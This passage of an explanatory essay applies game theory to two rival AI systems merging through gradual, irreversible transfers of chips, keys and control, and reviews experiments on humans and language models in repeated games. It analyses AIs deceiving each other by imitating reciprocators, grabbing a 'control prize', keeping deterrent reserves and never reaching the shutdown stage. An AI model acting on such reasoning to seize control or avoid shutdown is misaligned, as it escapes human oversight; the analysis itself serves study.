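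Dividing such a shift into stages does not necessarily help. If A's chance of winning rises by three percentage points in each of ten quick steps, no single step exceeds the surplus, but the rival still ends with at most 28 and does better by fighting at the start. A slow shift is safer because A can give its rival a larger share while the shift is under way. If two AIs took thousands of tiny steps in an afternoon, each betrayal would be small, but the overall change in power would be no slower.

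Powell explains the danger of surprise attacks in the same way. A state that decides to keep talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points while being struck first lowers it by the same amount, no division of the benefits will make both sides prefer peace to attacking. An exchange that leaves both AIs exposed at the same moment could create such a first-strike advantage.

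Some political scientists object that rivals who can see a dangerous shift coming should bargain over its cause. A rising state can cancel a weapons programme or pull troops back from a border, which limits what it can demand later. In a merger, the AI that stands to gain most from a dangerous step could first hand over whatever would let it exploit its advantage. This could lower W_k enough for the remaining gains to cover it. But the AI that disarms first is exposed until its rival makes the next transfer, so the AIs must also check that exchange for a control prize.

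## Can the rivals merge without ever reaching a last step?

Unraveling starts from a step that both AIs know is the last. If another step is always possible, an AI that cheats always has something to lose. Whether that deters it depends on how much it cares about the future.

The discount factor, δ, measures this: it is the weight of a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth

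1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

which is 5 if δ is 0.8 and 100 if δ is 0.99.

The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, an AI that does not mind waiting should still multiply the next round's payoff by 0.8, because that round may never happen. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) note that the two interpretations are equivalent in theory, and experimenters use random endings to study endless games in the laboratory.

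### Endings that nobody can foresee

Suppose each step has the same payoffs as in the ten-step merger (1 each if both AIs transfer, 2 for withholding alone and 0 if both withhold) and leads to another step with probability δ. Each AI plans to transfer until the other withholds, and then never to transfer again. An AI that follows this plan expects 1/(1 − δ), while one that withholds gets 2 now and nothing later, so transferring is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

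People respond to this difference. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with ones of fixed length. It found significantly less opportunism in the games with random endings, close to what the theory predicts. A later survey of such experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it, but that this alone does not lead most people to cooperate.

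Hiding the last step is not enough if both sides know an upper limit on the number of steps. The cryptographers Kol and Naor, who study how selfish parties might exchange secret information, point out that backward induction still works from that limit, even if it is exponentially distant. A merger with steps of equal size always has a limit, since two AIs that start with ten units each and hand over one at a time will run out after ten steps, whatever random device they use. A merger with no last step therefore needs transfers that keep getting smaller.

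### When the only punishment is to stop

In an ordinary repeated game, each round starts afresh. If two AIs lent each other hardware for a day at a time, either could respond to cheating by ending its loans, and the cheater would lose everything it had been receiving. When transfers are permanent, the cheater keeps what it already has. Its rival can only refuse to transfer more, and this threat becomes weaker as the merger progresses.

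Lockwood and Thomas (2002) worked out in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* what selfish players can achieve under this restriction. Each of two players chooses a level of cooperation, c, in every period and can never lower it. A player's payoff rises with the other's level and falls with its own. Disarmament is one of their applications, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. In a merger, c would be the share of an AI's resources that it has given to the successor.

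Suppose both players plan to follow the same rising path. A player that cheats in period t does best to stay at its old level, c(t−1), while its rival moves up to c(t) as planned. The worst its rival can do in return is to stay at c(t) for ever. Write π for a player's payoff in one period, with its own level first and the other's second. The plan is an equilibrium if, in every period,

π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(c(t), c(t)) + δ·π(c(t+1), c(t+1)) + δ²·π(c(t+2), c(t+2)) + …

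The left side is the value of cheating now and staying put, and the right side is the value of continuing.

This condition rules out any path on which cooperation reaches its limit. If the players made a final increase, either could skip its own and still benefit from the other's. It would lose nothing later, because its rival would have no further increases to withhold. So every increase must be followed by another, and cooperation approaches its limit without reaching it. The reasoning is the same as in the ten-step merger, but here it eliminates only the paths that end.

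### A path that stops short

One of Lockwood and Thomas's examples shows how far such a path can go. In each period, a player receives the other's level minus half the square of its own:

π = c(other) − c(own)²/2

When both players are at the same level c, each gets c − c²/2 per period. This is highest at c = 1, where each gets 0.5, so c = 1 is full cooperation.

If players could lower their levels again, a discount factor of 0.8 would let them start at full cooperation. A player that cheated would get 1 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while cooperating would be worth 0.5 per period, for a total of 2.5. But if levels are irreversible, a player that stays at 0 while its rival jumps to 1 gets 1 in every period from then on, for a total of 5.

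The players therefore have to move up gradually. On the best path, the two sides of the no-deviation condition are equal in every period, so a player is always just willing to continue. Comparing the condition in one period with the condition in the next gives

c(t+1) = c(1) + c(t)²/(2δ)

With δ at 0.8, the largest first step from which the levels converge is 0.4, so the rule becomes c(t+1) = 0.4 + c(t)²/1.6.

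| Period | Level of both players | Payoff in that period | Payoff per period after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.417 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.785 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.480 |

A player that cheats always gets a higher payoff at first, but its payoff never grows, while an honest player's does. A player that refuses the first step gets 0.4 in every period. A player that follows the whole path also averages 0.4 when each period is weighted by the discount factor.

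The players cannot speed this up by taking a bigger first step. When Lockwood and Thomas tried a first step of 0.4001, the levels needed to keep both players willing eventually rose past 0.8 and kept rising, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

The path converges to 0.8 because the discount factor, δ, is 0.8. At level c, a small increase lowers a player's payoff by about c for each unit added. The player gets its rival's next increase in return, which is worth 1 per unit but arrives a period later, so it counts for δ. The next increase must therefore be about c/δ times the current one to keep the player willing to continue. The increases can shrink and the path can settle while c is below δ, but above δ each increase would have to be larger than the last. The limit in this example is therefore δ, so more patient players get closer to 1, reaching a limit of 0.99 if δ is 0.99, but the limit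 stays below 1 whenever δ does.

Lockwood and Thomas prove that the limit is below full cooperation whenever payoffs are smooth, with no kinks or jumps. Close to full cooperation, players gain very little by increasing their levels together but can save much more by holding back. At a level of 0.95, if both players go up by 0.01, each gains about 0.0005 per period. A player that skips its own increase saves about 0.0095.

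The rivals lose little by never reaching full cooperation, because the last bit of cooperation adds so little to the payoff. At δ = 0.8, the limiting payoff is 0.48, or 96% of the maximum. The slow start reduces the payoff more, bringing the average over the whole path down to 80% of the maximum. At δ = 0.99, that average is 99%.

Some ability to take back concessions would help. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 1999), an earlier and longer version of the paper, lets players reduce their levels by a small fixed percentage. This makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat can go below its old level, but it also makes the punishment harsher. For small degrees of reversibility, the second effect is stronger. With any reversibility at all, sufficiently patient players can go straight to full cooperation.

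### Different payoffs, different limits

The shortfall disappears if payoffs rise in a straight line up to full cooperation and then bend. The ten-step merger has payoffs of this kind, because the loss from giving a unit and the gain from receiving one are the same for the tenth unit as for the first. If the AIs' patience, δ, is one half or less, nobody transfers anything. If δ is higher, the AIs can get as close as they like to a full transfer, with each step 1/(2δ) times the size of the one before.

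At δ = 0.8, the steps are 3.75 units, then 2.34, 1.46, 0.92 and so on, and each AI has handed over 9.91 of its ten units after ten rounds. As δ approaches 1, each step approaches half of the one before. The schedule with a small penalty for cheating also halved each step, but it needed the penalty to secure its last step, and this schedule has no last step.

Players who do not discount at all can do better with smooth payoffs too. *Monotone games with positive spillovers* (Gale 2001) studies games in which players can only increase their actions, so each increase is a partial commitment. Without discounting, only the eventual outcome matters to them. *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games* (Matthews 2011) restates Gale's main result: players can approach an outcome in equilibrium if and only if there is a path to it along which no player could ever do better alone than by continuing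 to the outcome. In Lockwood and Thomas's example, the path 0.5, 0.625, 0.695 and onward to 1 meets this condition. But an AI that discounted the future even slightly, or saw a small chance of the merger breaking off, would again fall short.

Approaching a goal in endless steps can be quick. Matthews shows that for a familiar class of smooth payoffs, players with very short rounds can get close to the goal almost at once, because they discount little from one round to the next. This would favour AIs, which could presumably complete a round much faster than two governments. With straight-line payoffs and a δ very close to 1, ten rounds would be enough to transfer 99.9% of the resources.

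### Paying by instalments

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, apply similar reasoning to a relationship in which only one side invests. A seller's investment benefits a buyer, who can take the benefit without paying, and no court can enforce a contract between them. If the seller invested everything at once, the buyer would have no reason to pay, but the seller can invest in instalments and wait for payment after each. The buyer pays as long as the remaining instalments are worth more than the payment it could avoid. The instalments must therefore gradually shrink and have no known last one.

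In their numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, and the relationship has a 10% chance of breaking down after each instalment. The ideal investment is 1, for a net gain of 1. The first instalment is 0.20, which produces a net gain of 0.70 even if nothing follows it. After five instalments, the total is 0.49 and the gain is 0.91. The total never exceeds 0.81, but on average the two parties get 90% of the ideal gain, because the first units of investment are the most valuable. Two AIs that took turns, or that contributed different things, would be in a similar position.

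Pitchford and Snyder warn that a fixed cost for each instalment would bring back the problem of the last step. Suppose that inspecting each transfer costs each AI 0.05. The whole merger is worth only 10 to each of them, so they could not sensibly go through more than 200 rounds, and backward induction could start from there. However, Pitchford and Snyder also suggest that even a merger with a known end might work if the AIs would do a small final favour for nothing, as a builder might hammer in the last nail for free.

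### Chips, keys and shutdowns

Resources in a merger cannot be divided indefinitely. If a unit is 10,000 computer chips, the 24th transfer on the schedule above would be less than one chip. Some transfer must therefore be the last, and both AIs can work out roughly when it will come. Two AIs that did not care about a single chip could ignore this, like the firms in Radner's cartel that accept slightly less than their best payoff.

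Control keys are a more serious problem because half a password doesn't unlock anything, so an AI either controls a system or doesn't. Shutdown is also all or nothing. If the merger never ends, both original AIs keep running, each with a small and shrinking reserve, and the last of the four stages proposed in 2017 never happens.

Matthews explains that when a goal is indivisible, backward induction can apply again, starting from the period in which the players reach the goal. Suppose two players take turns paying for a project that costs 10. It is worth 6 to the first and 8 to the second, and they get nothing until they have paid in full. Without discounting, they could split the cost in any way that left neither worse off. With a little discounting, the only equilibrium is for the first player to pay 2 and the second to pay 8, which leaves the second with no gain. A single indivisible item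 could therefore determine how two AIs divide the benefits of their merger.

Rivals may also never earn a bonus for completion. In another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player loses 0.5 for each unit of its own cooperation and gains 1 for each unit of the other's, plus an extra 1 if the other reaches full cooperation. Neither player ever reaches full cooperation, however patient they are, because a player's last increase would earn the bonus only for its rival. Their average payoffs approach 0.5, though full cooperation would give each of them 1.5. The completion gain, B, in the test for a safe last step differs from this bonus because an AI receives it only if it finishes too. If B is large enough, the last step is safe and the AIs don't need an endless sequence.

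### Seeing each transfer

All these results assume that players see each other's concessions exactly. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) shows that in a game of gradual, irreversible contributions to a public project, nobody ever contributes if there is even an arbitrarily small amount of smooth random noise in what the players observe. AIs that handed over physical hardware could count it, but there may be no exact way to measure things like influence or useful knowledge. Very small transfers would also be hard to tell apart from no transfer.

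Greater patience does not necessarily make up for poor observation. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that patience and the quality of observation jointly limit how strong the players' incentives to cooperate can be. Shorter rounds would make two AIs more patient from one round to the next but also give them less time to check each transfer.

Laboratory evidence on noise agrees with the theory, though people do not stop cooperating altogether. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* that imperfect monitoring persistently reduced contributions in a repeated public goods game. Irreversibility also reduced them, but only in the earlier periods. In another experiment, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, irreversibility had the opposite effect, and players produced more of the public good when they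 could not withdraw their contributions. If players can withdraw contributions, they can punish a cheat by taking their own back, but they can also take what others have contributed. Which matters more may depend on the details of the game.

### Adding a control prize

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, a cheat can stop cooperating, but it cannot attack its rival or seize what the rival has left. Suppose instead that an AI that cheats at any step also wins a control prize, W. Each AI has only ten units to transfer, so however they arrange the steps, the gains still to come must eventually fall below W. Cheating is better at that point, and the merger unravels from there back to the first step, so neither AI transfers anything.

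This happens even if W is only 0.01, however patient the AIs are. An endless sequence avoids the temptation at the last step only because the amount a cheat can gain shrinks along with the amount it can lose. With a prize of fixed size, the possible loss keeps shrinking but the possible gain does not. A large enough penalty for defecting, D, could restore cooperation, but it would also make an ordinary last step safe.

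The AIs could do better if the prize shrank along with their resources. At δ = 0.8, if they hand over 15% of what they still have in every round, they can resist a prize worth up to about 17% of their remaining resources. But a control prize is more likely to grow during a merger, because an AI becomes easier to overpower as it gives up its resources.

If the prize appears only after a certain point, the AIs can avoid reaching that point. Say that an AI with less than two units can no longer defend itself. Each could aim to transfer a total of eight units instead of ten, in steps of 3, 1.88, 1.17 and so on, and so never fall below two. They would get most of the benefits of merging, but each would permanently keep two units as a deterrent, much as the superpowers kept theirs.

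The rivals could also include a decisive step but hide which one it is. Halpern and Teague (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, consider parties who each hold part of a secret, such as a control key. Each wants to learn the whole secret and, as a second priority, wants as few others as possible to learn it. No procedure with a fixed running time works, because everyone would withhold their part in the last round, but a randomised procedure can.

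In a simple version, each round is real with probability β and otherwise a dummy, in which the parts exchanged are worthless. Nobody can tell which kind it is until that round's exchange is over. An AI that withholds its part gets the key alone if the round is real, but if the round is a dummy, it gets nothing and its rival ends the exchanges. Suppose having the key alone is worth 8 to each AI and sharing it is worth 3. Cheating brings 8β on average and cooperating eventually brings 3, so honest exchange is safe if β is at most 3/8.

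Halpern and Teague claimed that such procedures need at least three parties, but *Rational secret sharing revisited* describes one for two. However, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that no two-party procedure can work unless its designers know, or can at least bound, how much the parties value the possible outcomes. In the example, an AI that secretly valued sole control at 20 would cheat at β = 3/8, because it could expect 7.5 from cheating and only 3 from sharing. The method also works only if a real round looks like a dummy one, which is possible for a key but not for a data centre.

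## When does cooperation break down if both sides know the end?

A merger that ends in two shutdowns has a last step that both AIs can foresee. If each is certain that the other is selfish, neither makes even the first transfer. But Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that if one player sees a small chance that the other reciprocates, selfish players can have good reason to cooperate for most of a long game, even when they know exactly when it will end.

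### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

In the ten-step merger, each transfer lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that its rival is a reciprocator, which plays tit-for-tat: it transfers at the first step and then copies A's previous move. Assume for now that a rival that isn't a reciprocator always withholds. The table shows A's total payoff under two plans.

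| A's plan | Rival reciprocates | Rival always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold from the start | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer until the last step, then withhold | 11 | −1 |

A loses 1 in the last cell because it makes a single transfer, gets nothing back and stops. If p is the chance of meeting a reciprocator, withholding from the start is worth 2p on average and the other plan is worth 11p − (1 − p). The other plan is at least as good when p is at least 10%. With N steps the threshold is 1/N, which is 1% for a hundred steps.

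The threshold is also 1% if the AIs split the same ten units into a hundred smaller transfers, because every number in the table scales with the size of a step. A then gives up 0.1 instead of 1 to find out what kind of rival it faces.

A still plans to cheat at the last step, because withholding its final transfer earns it 11 against a reciprocator instead of 10. The reciprocator makes its last transfer, gets nothing for it, and ends with 8.

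This compares two plans and is not a full equilibrium, because a selfish rival would not withhold from the start. Withholding would reveal that it was selfish, and A would stop transferring. The rival does better by imitating a reciprocator for as long as A keeps transferring in response. With the payoffs of the ten-step merger, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish rival imitates tit-for-tat perfectly while more than 8/p + 2 steps remain. If p is 10%, that is 82 steps.

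If no other equilibrium is better for both sides, neither side withholds while more than 83 steps remain. In a merger of 1,000 steps, neither side would therefore withhold for at least the first 917, and in one of 10,000, for at least the first 9,917. The upper limit on the number of steps at which either side withholds depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

The ceiling can be much higher than necessary. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows withholding in the last ten rounds even when the rival is certain to be a reciprocator, although a selfish player should then withhold only in the last round. For a ten-step merger with p at 10%, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation, though the AIs may still cooperate.

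The last few steps show why cooperation breaks down. As before, a transfer at step nine is worthwhile for A only if it has at least an even chance of getting one in return, so A must be at least 50% sure that its rival is a reciprocator. If A was 10% sure at the start, it can reach 50% only if at least eight out of nine selfish rivals would have withheld by then. Otherwise, A stops before step nine.

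### What has to be in doubt

The doubt can be about what the other side knows. In one variation, A knows that its rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure that A knows. The rival imitates a reciprocator, hoping to deceive A, and A pretends to be deceived because it profits too. Kreps and colleagues add further layers of such doubt and conclude that cooperating until near the end is rational as long as the rival's selfishness is not common knowledge. Similarly, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

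But a security seeker differs from a reciprocator. After A transfers at step nine, a reciprocator transfers at step ten even if A is certain to cheat it, while a security seeker transfers only if it expects A to do so as well. Kreps and colleagues examine the security seeker's case separately and reach a weaker result, in which cooperation until the last few rounds is one equilibrium among several and constant defection is another.

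Cooperation also requires each AI to be unsure whether the other is greedy. Suppose everyone knows that A is greedy, while A's rival may be a security seeker. A will withhold at the last step, so even a security seeker will withhold there, and the merger unravels as before. An AI with a public record of greed therefore cannot keep a merger going just because its rival might be a security seeker.

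Even where the reputation argument works, the AIs cooperate only until near the end. Two selfish AIs that both transfer for nine steps and withhold at the tenth finish with 9 each out of a possible 10. That is a good result if the last step is a tenth of the hardware, but if it is the shutdown, or the key that decides who controls the successor, the AIs haven't merged.

### People who know when the game will end

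In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on subjects who played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, subjects knew they had a 50% chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat, and in another the chance was one in a thousand. Subjects in the first condition cooperated more and for longer. Andreoni and Miller judged the model a good predictor of what people do.

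Researchers had known for decades that people don't follow backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 and found that neither tutored nor untutored subjects behaved as the argument predicts.

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had students take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ended the game, or pass, which doubled both piles. The piles began at 40 cents and 10 cents. Backward induction predicts that the first player takes the larger pile at once, but only 7% did in the four-move version. Of the players who reached each later move, 38% took at the second, 65% at the third and 75% at the fourth. About 1% took at the first move in the six-move version, and 15% did in a four-move version with quadrupled stakes.

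The quarter of players who passed at the fourth move gave money away, since taking would have paid them more and no moves followed. McKelvey and Palfrey found that they could explain much of the behaviour by assuming players believed that about 5% of people were altruists who always pass. Selfish players then pass early on because they hope they are facing an altruist or someone imitating one. This is the same mechanism that Kreps and colleagues described, and it depends on a similarly small probability.

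Two experiments with chess players, who might be expected to reason further, got nearly opposite results. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had players at chess tournaments play the centipede game, and 69% of their games ended at the first move. Every grandmaster who moved first stopped at once. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) ran a similar experiment with other tournament players. Fewer than 4% of those games ended at the first move, and none of the grandmasters stopped there.

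Levitt and colleagues also had their players compete in a race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a small number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. Backward induction is the way to win this game, whatever a player thinks of the opponent, and many of the chess players managed it. Their skill at the race did not predict how they played the centipede game, so players who can reason backwards may still pass because they doubt that the opponent will stop. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory sessions also support this explanation. About 3% of students stopped immediately against other students, but about 30% did so against chess players.

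The two studies are hard to reconcile fully, but their results may differ because the two groups of players expected different things of their opponents. This suggests that whether AIs cooperate to the end depends at least as much on what each expects of the other as on how good they are at backward induction.

### Does cooperation unravel with practice?

People might cooperate in these games just because they are inexperienced, since most first play them in the laboratory. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. They also varied the payoffs to make cooperation more or less attractive. Subjects played many games, each with a new partner.

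At the start, people cooperated more in longer games and when the payoffs favoured it, although backward induction implies that neither length nor payoffs should matter. With practice, most settled on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as subjects gained experience, whatever the payoffs and length of the game. This unraveling was slow, and when the researchers simulated much longer play with a model of how their subjects learned, cooperation could survive for a very long time in the conditions that favoured it most.

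The unraveling of cooperation may also stop on its own. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the games for about a week, and then its timing settled. Around 40% of the players refused to join the unraveling even though this cost them money, and their presence gave the others a reason to keep cooperating for most of each game.

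In practice, cooperation seems to hold up better against a known end when players can respond almost instantly. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea let pairs switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a one-minute game. In most conditions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When they divided the minute into eight rounds, the rate was less than half that. Cooperation rose as they divided the minute into more rounds.

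Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, compared how people played such games when the ending was known and when it was random. Players who knew when the game would end cooperated at least as much as those who didn't. They switched sharply to defection just before the end, but learned to delay the switch as they gained experience.

A player who defects half a second before the other side exploits it for only that half second, which hardly seems worth the lost cooperation. Like Radner's firms, players can ignore a gain that small. These experiments are probably the best evidence from people that dividing a merger into many quick steps would help, even with a known end. However, the evidence applies only to games like these, in which every moment is worth the same and a player gains nothing special by defecting in the final second.

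### Language models and random endings

Researchers have run many of the same games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They describe the rules and the history of play in a written prompt, and the model replies with its move. Most studies use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

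In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They prompted each model with the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round, and told it to maximise its total score. Strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

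| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can keep selfish players cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least one half, and only the last row falls below that. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, as theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out after two of the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that a sample of the models' written explanations often referred to the time horizon and the opponent's likely strategy. However, each tournament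 ran only once and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase, so the exact rates are less informative than the contrast between the two models.

Other studies find models much less sensitive to the chance of another round. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that repeating a game raised cooperation by about the same amount whatever that chance was. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models using the design of Dal Bó's experiment on people. Games either ended at random or lasted one, two or four rounds, with the number known in advance. Each player received 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 100 and the other player 10. The table compares the models' cooperation rates, in per cent, with those of Dal Bó's subjects.

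| What the players knew | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 21.9 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 10.3 |
| Two rounds | 37.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 10.1 |
| Four rounds | 46.9 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| 0% chance of another round | 31.2 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 9.2 |
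| 50% chance of another round | 48.4 | 22.7 | 100.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| 75% chance of another round | 36.6 | 13.5 | 98.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 65.9 | 37.6 |

A one-round game is the same as a game with a 0% chance of another round. People treated the two alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time in the one-round game and always cooperated in the game with a 0% chance of another round. Merely mentioning another round seems to have swayed it.

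The models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, hardly cooperated. They appear to have solved a single round correctly and ignored the others, rather than used backward induction. They defected just as consistently when there was a 75% chance of another round, even though that game has no known last round to reason back from and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) documents this in the written reasoning of small models of the same kind, which often worked out the expected payoff of one turn and then defected. When Qwen3-8B was reminded that the best move in a single round may not bring the highest total score, the gap between its cooperation rate with generous opponents and its lower rate with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 percentage points.

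### When the model knows which round is the last

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the most detailed test of known endings and covers 25 models. Each prompt specified ten rounds with the same player, gave the current round number, and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, as a percentage pooled across ten games. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest included public goods games.

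| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

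Three of the Claude models cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before, or only a little less. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated until round nine and almost never did after that. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout.

The last-round defection did not spread to earlier rounds in any of these models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round nine as in round eight, although a player that expected its opponent to reason the same way would have stopped cooperating sooner. Cooperation declined steadily in the earlier rounds because some opponents defected constantly and the models soon stopped cooperating with them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected.

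Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the selfish player that Kreps and colleagues describe, who builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. The models' written reasoning fits this description, since it mentions trust and reputation until round nine and turns to strategy and defection in round ten. But the newest models in the study played only against fixed strategies. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so a model could do this without taking its reputation into account.

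The numbers are also uncertain because each of the newest models played each opponent in each game only once, and the paper gives conflicting sample sizes, with 56 to 90 games per model in one place and as few as seven in another. Differences of a few percentage points between two rounds are therefore unreliable, but the contrast between the Claude and Gemini models in round ten is large enough to trust.

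For a partner, the important comparison is between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated at nearly the same rate in round nine (54.1% and 55.6%). In round ten, one stopped cooperating completely while the other's rate didn't change.

Smaller models often show no sign of responding to the last round. In a public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a random ending than when it had a known one. But it did not cut its contributions in the last round, as a selfish player would and as many people do. Models with fewer parameters contributed the same amount in both kinds of game.

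Jung and colleagues had groups of five small models play each other repeatedly in ten-round matches to look for the slow unraveling seen in people. The first defection did not reliably move earlier from one match to the next, because the models often switched back and forth or defected early for no obvious reason. When the researchers told two of the five to keep cooperating whatever happened, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were ordinary models. The reasoning models responded much like the people who played alongside resilient cooperators.

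Models that do defect when the end is known can look entirely rational. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a game of indirect reciprocity, in which players decide whether to help a partner and any help they get in return comes from someone else. When the end was known and players could not gossip about each other, most models defected consistently, and only GPT-4o mini cooperated with any regularity, 23% of the time. As with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, it is hard to tell whether such models reasoned back from the end or defected just because that is the better move in any single round.

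The centipede game separates these explanations better, because taking the larger pile early makes sense only for a player who thinks about later moves. Affonso included versions with six and ten moves. In three pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned at length before answering, the reasoning version scored higher on a measure of strategic depth that included the centipede. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave models two six-move centipedes, one of which ends with an equal division if nobody takes. The equal division encourages players to continue, but backward induction predicts that the first player will take immediately in both versions. As the title indicates, conditioning the models on how much weight to give another player's payoff made their behaviour more like people's.

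### Hidden endings

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated in 89–95% of valid responses through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. This result doesn't show how models behave when they know the end, because the prompt never told them when the game would end. The paper's first version mistakenly treated the cooperation as a departure from backward induction, and the second version corrects this.

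Cooperation can break down even when the players don't know when the game will end. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) reports 250 games of 30 rounds played by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was told only that each game would probably continue. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, concluded that the opponent would never retaliate, and defected for the other 23. A sentence-by-sentence analysis of its reasoning showed that it decided to defect soon after it became confident in its estimate of the opponent.

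Against tit-for-tat, the same model made the opposite mistake. After a period of mutual defection, it increasingly took its opponent for one that always defects, so it never tried to restore cooperation. In 94.6% of the rounds in which it ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat opponent, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning. A merger could break down long before its last step if one AI mistook the other's patience for weakness or its retaliation for hostility.

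### From points to lasting goals

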